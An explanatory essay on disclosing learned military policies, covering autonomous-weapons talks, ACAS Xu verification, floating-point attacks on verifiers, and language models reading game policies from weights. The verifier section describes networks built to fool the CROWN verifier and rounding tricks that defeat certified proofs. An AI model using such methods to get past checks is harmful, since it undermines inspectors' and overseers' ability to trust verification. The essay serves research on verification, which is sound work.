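# What a state discloses when it discloses a learned military policy: weights, specifications and test records

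## What there is to disclose in a learned policy

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to fly aircraft, steer boats, sort sensor data and propose targets. In older automated systems, programmers wrote the rules for choosing what to do next. Many newer systems compute the choice with a neural network, a long calculation whose numbers nobody wrote by hand. A computer finds these numbers through training, in which it repeatedly tries the network on example situations or in simulation and adjusts the numbers to improve the results. The resulting system may work very well, but its engineers can't necessarily predict what it will do in a situation they never tried.

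A state that fields such a system may still want a rival to know how it will act. If two navies have uncrewed boats in the same strait, both lose if one mistakes a routine manoeuvre for an attack. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for steps that guard against such mistakes. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe these measures as reducing risk through transparency and cooperation, whereas traditional arms control relies on agreed limits and reductions. But the neural network that controls a boat is a file of numbers, and a rival can have that file without knowing what the boat will do.

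### From three numbers to billions

In machine learning, a policy is a function that takes what a system has observed and returns an action, or a probability for each action. A thermostat has a simple policy, which is to heat when the temperature is below 19 degrees and not otherwise. A learned policy is implemented by a neural network whose numbers, called weights, are set by training and stored as a file.

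Take an uncrewed patrol boat with two sensor readings, the speed at which another ship is closing (in metres per second) and its distance (in kilometres). The boat has two possible actions: fire a warning flare, or wait. Suppose training has produced three weights: 0.5, −2 and 1. The network multiplies and adds:

score = 0.5 × speed − 2 × distance + 1

If the score is above zero, the boat fires the flare. A ship 2 km away and closing at 10 metres per second scores 5 − 4 + 1 = 2, so the boat fires. The same ship at 4 km scores 5 − 8 + 1 = −2, so the boat waits. Designers who prefer probabilities can pass the score through the logistic function, a standard formula that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. A score of 2 then becomes a 0.88 probability of firing the flare and a score of −2 becomes 0.12, and the boat chooses at random with those odds.

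Anyone who has these three weights can work out the policy for every ship at every speed. The boat fires a flare whenever the distance is less than half a kilometre plus a quarter of a kilometre for each metre per second of closing speed. Knowing this reassures a rival, but it also helps the rival get round the policy. A captain who wants a close look at the boat draws a flare at 3 km if he approaches at 10 metres per second, but at 2 metres per second he can get to 1 km unchallenged.

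Larger networks do the same multiplying and adding, in layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum, replaces it with zero if it is negative (in one common design), and passes the result to the next layer. Without the replacement with zero, any stack of layers would reduce to one formula like the boat's. Instead, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and each pattern of on and off units has its own formula. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns and a hundred units up to about 10^30, although many of these never occur.

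In a large network, a single weight also has no meaning on its own. In the boat example, the weight of 0.5 is the amount that one extra metre per second adds to the score. In a network with billions of weights, each weight multiplies an intermediate result that no engineer assigned a meaning to, and its effect on the action depends on which other units are active.

### Two senses of knowing a policy

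Knowing a policy can mean being able to run it, which gives the action for any particular input, or being able to say what it does across all inputs, for example that the boat never fires at a ship that is moving away. School algebra is enough to get from the first kind of knowledge to the second for the three-weight boat, but not for a network with billions of weights. A rival who receives such a network's weights and the code to run them can run the policy on any input and still can't say what it does in general.

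Testing the policy on every possible input would take too long. Twenty sensor readings with 100 levels each make 100^20, or 10^40, possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 3 × 10^23 years, and the universe is roughly 1.4 × 10^10 years old. Twenty readings is a modest number, and if the policy also takes in the readings from one moment earlier, the count rises to 10^80.

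Neighbouring inputs often lead to the same action, and engineers who test ordinary machines rely on this to avoid trying every input. A weights file doesn't guarantee it, because somewhere between two neighbouring inputs a unit may switch from off to on, and the action may change as a result. A rival who fears a surprise attack cares about exactly these rare cases. For small networks, mathematical methods can sometimes prove a statement about a whole range of inputs at once, but the computation required rises steeply as networks grow.

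The other hope is to read the weights themselves, using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break a trained network into components that a person can understand. Fujimoto and Benz doubt that arms controllers can rely on this yet, because they think the methods are not mature enough to give conclusive evidence that experts across the field would accept. They compare the problem with verifying the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. There is no comparable measurement for a neural network. This is a judgement in a position paper, not an experimental result, but it fits the arithmetic above.

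### What a state can hand over

In this section, the discloser is the state that reveals something about its policy, and the rival is the state that has to judge the policy from what is revealed. Besides the weights, the discloser could hand over a specification, which is a written statement, in words or formulas, of how the system is meant to act. A loose example is "The boat warns ships that approach fast at close range." A hand-programmed machine's specification can be nearly the same as its program, but somebody writes a learned policy's specification separately from the network, and the network may depart from it, especially in situations that were scarce in training. A specification is still attractive because it covers situations that nobody has tested and an officer can read it in an afternoon.

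A test record is a log of the situations a system was put in and what it did in each. Unlike a specification, it is evidence of actual behaviour. But the discloser usually picks the situations, and tests can miss rare behaviour even in the situations they cover. If a boat controlled by the policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing a flare at a harmless fishing vessel each time it meets one, there is about a 37% chance that a thousand independent trials will show no flare.

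Whatever the discloser hands over, the rival will wonder whether it concerns the boats at sea. An identity proof is evidence that the weights in use are the same, number for number, as a reference copy, the file or object used for comparison. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any length. Changing even one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. Matching hashes therefore mean matching files, which is the idea behind proposals for hashing a deployed model. The discloser can publish the hash and keep the weights secret. The rival can then learn, for example, that the policy is the one tested last year, but can't learn from the hash what the policy does.

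Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work in much the same way. They argue that most of the verification problem is identifying which models, data and code someone used, so that inspectors can then test them. Identification gets inspectors the right file, but what they can predict from it still depends on the tests. The scheme is for AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, so it would not cover a small network aboard a boat. They add that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

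Even the right weights don't fully determine what the boat does. That depends on its running system, which is the weights together with the code, number format, inputs, instructions and guards that turn them into action. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change a result. A recalibrated radar gives the same network different readings. Many systems also have a run-time guard, a hand-written rule that checks or overrides the network's output while the system operates. If a guard on the patrol boat forbids flares near a fuel tanker, the boat will wait even if the network's output is "fire", and a rival with only the weights would wrongly expect it to launch a flare.

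For any disclosure of this kind, whether by a navy or by a hobbyist who publishes a game-playing program, we can ask four questions. What did the discloser make available, what could a reader predict from it, what did it leave out, and how did it disadvantage the discloser? If the navy in the example published its three weights, a reader could predict every output of the network. The disclosure would leave out the tanker guard, and it would disadvantage the navy because rival captains would learn to approach slowly.

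### What states owe each other now

No international agreement appears to oblige a state to disclose any of this. States agree that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons, but binding standards specific to them remain "virtually non-existent", Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The nearest existing duty is to review new weapons for legality. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, reminded delegates in March that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires such reviews. But each state reviews its own weapons, and rivals take no part.

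The main forum for new rules is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements for a possible agreement. On sharing between states, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft of that December, only encourages a voluntary exchange of practices in legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. That exchange would cover how a state reviews a weapon, but not weights or test logs.

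The same drafts led to a dispute over the words "predictable" and "reliable". Neither word appears in the December version. By July 2026 the draft contained a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep that paragraph. Russia objected to it on 2 September. According to the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Russian delegate said that the concepts were unclear, that he could not tell how anyone would apply them in practice, and that Russia would be willing to work on definitions.

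The complaint had some merit, whatever its motive. A network with no randomness returns the same action every time it gets the same input, so in that sense it is perfectly predictable, but there may still be nobody who can state how it behaves across 10^40 inputs. Pakistan's delegate answered that predictability means people can anticipate what the system will do, and reliability means that it does so consistently. He argued that without traceability and explainability, no one can investigate an incident afterwards or hold a person accountable. Australia was prepared to accept the paragraph, though another United Nations transcript records its delegate noting that it is difficult to use terms that have separate technical meanings.

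The chair tried to save the paragraph. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that he had kept the terms and added clarifications of what they required. But the report that the group adopted in the early hours of 5 September contains none of the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post article of 26 September, which reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors on the final day and removed the language that required weapons to operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had reviewed.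 The final report still states that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

The deleted wording would have changed less for a rival than the dispute over it suggests. The text was not a treaty, as France's delegate pointed out on 3 September. As Pakistan read it, predictability was meant to let a weapon's own users judge its effects before an attack. A state could have fully met that standard without showing its neighbours anything. But the wording would have given other governments a reason to ask what evidence of predictability a state had.

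The question then went to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Around 100 countries backed binding rules on a fairly short timetable, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, puts most of the blame on Russia. It cites diplomats who describe deliberate Russian obstruction and say the American delegation was wary of a binding treaty but looked for a compromise.

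The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* adds that it remains undecided whether the accord would be legally binding. Any one of the 128 members can still block it.

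## ACAS Xu: one collision-avoidance rule as a table, a network and a set of proofs

Aviation engineers have had to work out in some detail what would make a learned policy predictable. Their favourite test case is ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X. It issues turn instructions when another aircraft comes too close. Unusually, its decision rule exists both as a table of numbers and as a set of small neural networks, and researchers have tried to prove a list of statements about those networks.

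### A table computed from a model of two aircraft

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table and an attempt to shrink it. The underlying model has two aircraft: the ownship, which carries the system, and the intruder. Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Of the five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" means the ownship need not turn, and the other four are left or right turns at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

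The model is a Markov decision process, which means that the current state and the chosen advisory are enough to give the probability of each possible next state. The designers attach a large penalty to near-collisions and smaller ones to disruptive alerts. Each advisory in each state then has a score:

score = immediate penalty + average of the best scores available in the possible next states, weighted by their probability

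Dynamic programming computes these scores backwards from the end of an encounter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision scores −1,000 and a turn alert −5. If flying straight on carries a 2% risk of collision, it scores −20. If a left turn cuts the risk to 0.5%, it scores −5 for the alert and −5 for the remaining risk, so the left turn is better at −10. The program then uses the best score in each state as the value of arriving there when it scores the moment before, and repeats this back to the start of the encounter.

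The full result takes hundreds of gigabytes. The engineers reduced it by a factor of 180 by dropping states in regions where the scores change smoothly, which left 120 million grid points with five scores each, or a little over 2 gigabytes. Because sensors are imprecise, the system considers several likely states in flight. It rounds each one to the nearest grid point, averages their scores and picks the advisory with the best result.

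This table is easier to check than a large network. A program can go through its 120 million grid points in seconds and settle any question about a single lookup, such as whether the table ever recommends a left turn towards an intruder on the left. To find out why a left turn scores better than a right turn, however, the reader also needs the model and the penalties.

### Forty-five small networks

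Two gigabytes is trivial for a modern computer but too much for certified avionics, where the engineers thought anything under 120 megabytes would do, so Julian and his co-authors trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The obvious training method, which minimises the average squared error, gave accurate scores but poor advisories, because the best two advisories in a state often have nearly equal scores and a tiny error can swap them. The team changed the training to penalise errors more heavily when they were likely to swap the ranking, and the share of turn advisories that the network preserved rose from 72–74% to 90–94%.

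Their first network had about 600,000 weights and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the table's size. It differed from the table at 2.02% of grid points, or about 2.4 million. It was also 50 times slower than a table lookup. To fix this, the team split the table by previous advisory (five values) and time until loss of vertical separation (nine values), and trained one network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as input and outputs five scores. It has only six layers of 45 units and about 11,000 weights, and only one network runs at a time, which solved the speed problem.

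In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision probability of 1.451 × 10^−4, compared with 1.472 × 10^−4 for the table. If every encounter counted equally, that would be 1,451 near-collisions against 1,472, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The networks reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7% for the table.

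Before reaching these figures, Julian and colleagues saw more reversals in simulation than they expected, even though the networks' advisories matched the table well. They investigated and found that the system adjusts the table's scores while it runs, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too early. These "online costs" aren't in the table and work much like a run-time guard. A rival with a perfect copy of the table but without the online costs would have mispredicted some advisories.

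### Ten properties and a solver

Checking every grid point isn't enough for the networks, because they accept any distance, angle and speed, not only the values on the grid. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove general statements about the networks instead. They used an early prototype of the 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers of 50.

A property in their sense has a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. Property 3, in words, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network will not output "clear of conflict". As a formula:

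if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores

Here ρ is the distance in feet, θ is the direction of the intruder in radians (so the intruder is within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead), ψ is the intruder's relative heading (3.14 would be head-on), and the two v's are speeds in feet per second. In these networks the lowest score marks the best advisory, the reverse of the table above.

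To prove the property, the solver searches for an input that breaks it. It combines the input condition, the network's equations and the negation of the output condition, and checks whether all of these can be true together. If they can't, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

The difficulty is that each unit, which outputs max(0, x) for a weighted sum x, can be on or off. Once the solver has fixed one case for every unit, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, solves these efficiently. But 300 units with two cases each make 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90.

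Reluplex avoids most of them. It leaves each unit's case undecided for as long as possible, allowing mismatches between a unit's input and output and repairing them one by one. It splits the problem into a unit's two cases only after repairing that unit five times. It also computes the range of values that each unit can take. For example, suppose the sum inside a unit is the patrol boat's formula, 0.5 × speed − 2 × distance + 1. If the property concerns only ships slower than 4 metres per second and at least 2 km away, the sum is never above 2 − 4 + 1 = −1, so the unit is always off and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the ranges to settle the rest.

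They tried ten properties, with these results:

| | Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, no answer in time on 4 |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
| 3 | Intruder close ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
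| 4 | Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Failed |
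| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held |

Property 8 failed because of a real defect. The solver found an input for which the network's advisory differed from the table's, and the team planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. They may well be right, but that would mean the written specification was wrong and the network was the better guide to what the designers wanted. The solver reached no result on property 7, the only one that covered a network's whole input range.

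Katz and colleagues also tested one network at five arbitrary points to see whether small changes in the inputs would alter the advisory. At two of the five, a change of at most 0.05 in each input could produce a different one.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

The same paper proves that the general problem is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it quickly. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, including many scheduling and routing problems, and nobody has found one in half a century of trying.

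For network properties, checking a proposed solution is easy, since one run of the network shows whether an input breaks the property. For the translation, Katz and colleagues start with a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which other researchers had already shown to be NP-complete. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three entries, of which at least one must be true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can represent a clause:

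y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

If any of the three entries is true, y is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The network then adds up the y values of all n clauses. Some extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

This is the worst case, and the ACAS Xu networks were much easier to verify. Still, proving property 1 on 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

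The result also suggests that a discloser can more easily show a rival that a property fails than that it holds. One input is enough to show a failure, and the rival can check it in a moment, but showing that the property holds may take an argument with hundreds of thousands of cases. When a property held, Reluplex reported only that it did, and Katz and colleagues left it to future work to produce proofs that an outsider could check. Without such a proof, the rival has to get the weights and run a solver, or take the discloser's word.

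### Safe steps, unsafe sequences

Each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory at one instant. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the next inputs. It also determines which of the 45 networks runs next.

Property 3 constrains a single step, so satisfying it shows little about whether the aircraft avoid a collision. Two aircraft that meet its conditions are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they pass each other in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and engineers count a separation under 500 feet at the same height as a near mid-air collision. The network outputs a turn, as the property requires, but the turn is useless by then. Avoiding the collision depends on the advice the network gave half a minute earlier.

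Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favour the system. They divided the near-collisions into 1,267,200 small sets of states and worked backwards, calculating for each set where the aircraft must have been one second before. They kept only the earlier states in which the networks would have issued the advisory that leads to the near-collision, and repeated the step. If no earlier states remained, that set was unreachable. If the steps led back to two aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where the system is not yet active, they had a complete path from an ordinary start to a near-collision.

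To keep the number of states finite, they rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before running the networks. They then replayed each suspicious path with the original networks, without rounding.

Bak and Tran usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow ownship starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but still doesn't get out of the way. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the ownship back into its path when the ownship was already moving clear. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's direction passes through "directly behind", where the angle jumps from −π to π. Bak and Tran think that this jump in one of the network's inputs, which reflects no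 sudden movement by either aircraft, is probably the cause.

Ordinary testing would have shown that something was wrong, but it would have led a tester to conclude that only slow drones were at risk. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. With both aircraft at the same height, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. Across all 150 million runs, the ownship in these near-collisions never flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 882. When the aircraft started at different heights, there was on average one near-collision in about 14 batches.

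All this is compatible with the low collision rate that Julian and colleagues measured. The system can have a low average rate over millions of encounters and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for one range of ownship speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and required checking 3.7 million cases. It applies only to the version of the network that rounds its inputs, so a state that wanted to rely on the proof would have to fly that version. They point out that a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table, which is what the network was built to compress.

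### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A proof about a network's equations usually assumes exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every step. Katz and colleagues' solver also used rounded numbers, because exact fractions are at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and acknowledged that this increased confidence but was not a guarantee.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tried to break such proofs. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then used a verifier called MIPVerify to prove that no pixel changes within a small limit would change a given image's label. They darkened each image to a point where the proof succeeded but would have failed if the image were darkened by another ten-millionth. Then they took the permitted change that came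 closest to altering the label and adjusted its pixels at random, by amounts far too small to see, until rounding errors changed the label.

The researchers tried 32 images from each of the two collections on five standard implementations of the network's arithmetic, some for ordinary processors and some for graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. For the photographs, the count ranged from 6 out of 32 with one implementation to 25 out of 32 with another, using the same weights. A proof that holds for the weights can therefore fail for the running system because of rounding, which also affects large models.

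The images in this experiment were altered to make them borderline cases, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images. Jia and Rinard did not try their attack on ACAS Xu, where the inputs come from sensors and an attacker would have trouble controlling them to seven decimal places.

In the same paper, Jia and Rinard also built a network specifically to fool a second verifier, CROWN. CROWN certified the network as robust, but they found inputs that changed its output on all five implementations. This attack should concern arms controllers more than the paper's other one. A network's designer usually wants the proof to be right, but a state that chooses the weights and has to satisfy an inspector might not.

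Verifiers can allow for rounding by keeping a safe upper and lower bound on every intermediate result. These bounds are valid only for a particular way of doing the arithmetic, so the state would have to disclose the code and the chip along with the weights.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list the networks used this July in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ACAS Xu networks are still among them, at 13,000 weights each. The largest is an image classifier with 138 million weights, and the tools had six hours to answer 18 questions about it. A network's inclusion in the competition does not show that any tool can verify it. The questions are often narrow, for example whether small changes to one particular picture can change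 its label.

Rounding has also caused problems for the organisers. The older rules tolerated small numerical errors, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right. This year the organisers ran every claimed counterexample on one fixed software version and classified borderline cases separately. Ladner and colleagues concede that they still have no verdict on such cases that would hold for every implementation.

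Verifiers have become easier to build. A small team at Stony Brook University produced the runner-up by having an AI model, mostly Claude Opus 4.8, write the code over two months. A rival's engineers could probably write their own verifier and would not have to trust the discloser's.

None of this makes it feasible to prove such properties of large models. A language model with 100 billion weights is more than 700 times the size of the largest network in the competition and about 7.5 million times the size of an ACAS Xu network, and the worst-case effort doubles with every additional unit. Faster chips are unlikely to close that gap. They also wouldn't solve the problem of specifying what to prove. Property 3 fits on two lines because each input is a physical quantity, so "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles, but nobody knows how to write "the other side is bluffing" as a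 range of values for the words in a diplomatic cable.

### The version in the standard

The published standard for ACAS Xu appears to use the table. An agenda from RTCA (2021), an American body that sets avionics standards, gives 9 September 2020 as the date of the standard's approval. The algorithms are in a separate volume, *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020), which EUROCAE, RTCA's European partner, sells to non-members for 560 euros. The volume's description of the algorithms does not cover "the process of optimizing the lookup tables", according to the scope text in the catalogue of GlobalSpec, a supplier of technical standards. Irfan, Julian and colleagues, in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, also describe the whole ACAS X family as working from tables and the networks as recent research. So the near-collisions that Bak and Tran found occurred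 with a prototype and are not evidence that drones built to the standard turn into the path of other aircraft.

A reader can learn different things about the system's behavior from each of the four forms. The table lets a reader check every single-step decision, though it omits the online costs. The simulations are the only source for how often things go wrong in typical traffic, but they are a poor guide to where failures occur. The proofs rule out a bad advisory across a whole range of inputs, but only for the ten properties someone thought to check. The weights are the hardest of the four to read, but they allowed Bak and Tran to check a property outside those ten.

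The weights are also the most dangerous form to give away. Bak and Tran's search finds a starting position, heading and speed from which an intruder flying straight will come within 500 feet of the drone. For a civil system, this result identifies a fault to fix. A rival who had the weights of a military drone's network could run the same search to plan an interception.

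## Small game-playing networks whose behaviour was read from their weights

A solver can prove or disprove only the properties that someone has specified, as the engineers did for ACAS Xu. A rival who holds the weights would rather know what the network does overall. In November 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that a language model can work this out for small networks using only the printed weights. Their result is the strongest recent evidence against the view that weights reveal little about behaviour, and other researchers tried to reproduce it within the month.

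### Naming a game from 17,253 numbers

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) used four small networks that had each learned a simplified arcade game by trial and error. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI language model, each network's 17,253 weights as text and asked which game the network played. Astra could not run code, but it identified all four: Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway.

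*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), which repeated the study's main experiments with another model, lists the remaining results. Astra recognised the circles, squares and triangles that three image-generating networks draw, but it sketched them all as outlines, whereas the networks draw them filled in. In all four attempts, it failed to tell from the weights which of two small language models had learned to flatter its users.

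Takehi and colleagues describe their results as early and released complete logs. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the evidence is thin because it consists of three or four correct answers to toy problems that the researchers designed themselves.

### A map of the board

The task was easier than the number of weights suggests, because most of the weights connect to labelled inputs. Each network takes as input a 10 × 10 board in five channels, and the prompt labels each channel by role, such as the player's own position, moving objects or obstacles. Each of the 500 inputs therefore represents one kind of thing in one cell. Every input feeds 32 units in the first layer, so these connections account for 16,000 weights, or 93% of the network.

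Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that three lines of code turn these weights into a picture. For each input, the code computes

size = √(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₂²)

where the w's are the 32 weights that leave the input. Larger sizes get a stronger colour. In the Breakout network, the player's channel shows a line along the bottom of the board, where the paddle moves. In the Pac-Man network, the maze appears. Goedecke thinks that most people could name at least three of the four games from these pictures. When a commenter disagreed that they were obvious, he put this down to unfamiliarity with the toy games that researchers tend to use. That reply is fair, but it concedes that the method works best for someone who already knows the likely candidates.

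*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) explains why such pictures form. Training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to its input. If nothing ever appears in a cell, that input is always zero and its weights keep their small starting values, so the picture is close to a record of where objects appeared during training. Disclosing the weights could therefore harm a military. If a boat's network took in its radar image cell by cell, a rival might see from the weights which approaches the navy had trained it for and which it had neglected.

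The same team, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, confirmed the original result. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, named the right game in all 12 of their attempts. When the team shuffled the weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers had come from the weights.

The researchers then trained networks on three games that were not in the original study. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes and the player hits them with the action that normally means "do nothing". Astra found all nine holes and named the game in each of three runs, but it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging the ship's bullets. Astra described the movement almost exactly, but it missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger in every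 run. In the last game, "up" and "down" fire shots. One of three runs inferred this because both actions have strong weights although the player never leaves its row.

Astra was good at working out where things are but poor at working out what the actions do. A rival captain cares more about the actions, because he already knows where ships sail in the strait and wants to know what sets off the flare.

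### Recall and guesswork

The four networks in Kundu's replication each play a different Atari game. Their input is the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of a grid, which makes the layout of the board harder to see. Each network has 13,586 weights, and all four have the same inputs and 18 actions, so a network's shape doesn't indicate which game it plays. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right every time for Pong and Freeway, four times out of five for Breakout, and never for Ms. Pac-Man.

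The Freeway network was recognisable from its action scores, because every action that includes "up" had a large fixed bonus and the player in Freeway is a chicken that has to cross a road. For Pong and Breakout, Claude picked out the memory bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to what it remembered of each game's memory layout. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but remembered no layout that fitted them. Kundu concludes that Claude found the bytes by reading the weights but named them from recall. No public layout exists for the inputs of a military system, so a rival would need the disclosing state to provide one.

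Claude also recognised all 10 untrained networks that Kundu included as controls, which shows that it doesn't find a purpose in every set of numbers. But when the weights were hard to interpret, its answers followed its expectations. Kundu gave it the middle layers of three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on romanised Japanese and one on English. Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. In another test, Kundu padded four control networks with unused inputs and actions so that they all had the same shape. That shape happened to match LunarLander, a well-known task, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was about 82%.

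*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a sceptical test of the same ability, describes reading behaviour from weights as "local arithmetic plus priors". This description fits Kundu's results quite well. It also suggests that a state could mislead a reader of the weights by making its network resemble something familiar.

A rival can try to read a network's weights for almost nothing. Kundu's Atari readings cost about 20 cents each, and Willison got an answer from a model running on his own computer (*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, 2026). That smaller model is less dependable. Goworek and colleagues found that it named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts.

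### Recovering a whole program

A game's name doesn't tell a rival what the network will do next. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, asked for predictions that a computer could check exactly. The networks play a repeated game, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Each network has three inputs: two show the opponent's last action, and one marks the first round. There are 32 hidden units, which also receive their own previous values, and two outputs. Counting one added constant for each hidden unit and output, this gives

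3 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 × 2 + 34 = 1,218 weights

Each network implements a state machine, which is a list of states with an action for each and a rule for moving between them. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies whatever the opponent did last:

| State | Action | If the opponent cooperates | If the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Cooperate | Stay in A | Go to B |
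| B | Defect | Go to A | Stay in B |

A simplified network with one hidden unit shows how weights can hold such a machine. Let d be 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise, and let the unit compute

memory = max(0, d + r × previous memory)

The network defects whenever the memory is above 0.5. If the weight r is 0, the unit retains only the last round, and the network plays tit-for-tat. If r is 1, a single defection stays in memory permanently and the network never cooperates again, a strategy known as grim. If r is 0.6, the memory of a single defection goes from 1 to 0.6 to 0.36, so the network retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again. All three versions behave identically against an opponent who always cooperates, so a rival could identify the strategy from r but not from a test record of a peaceful period.

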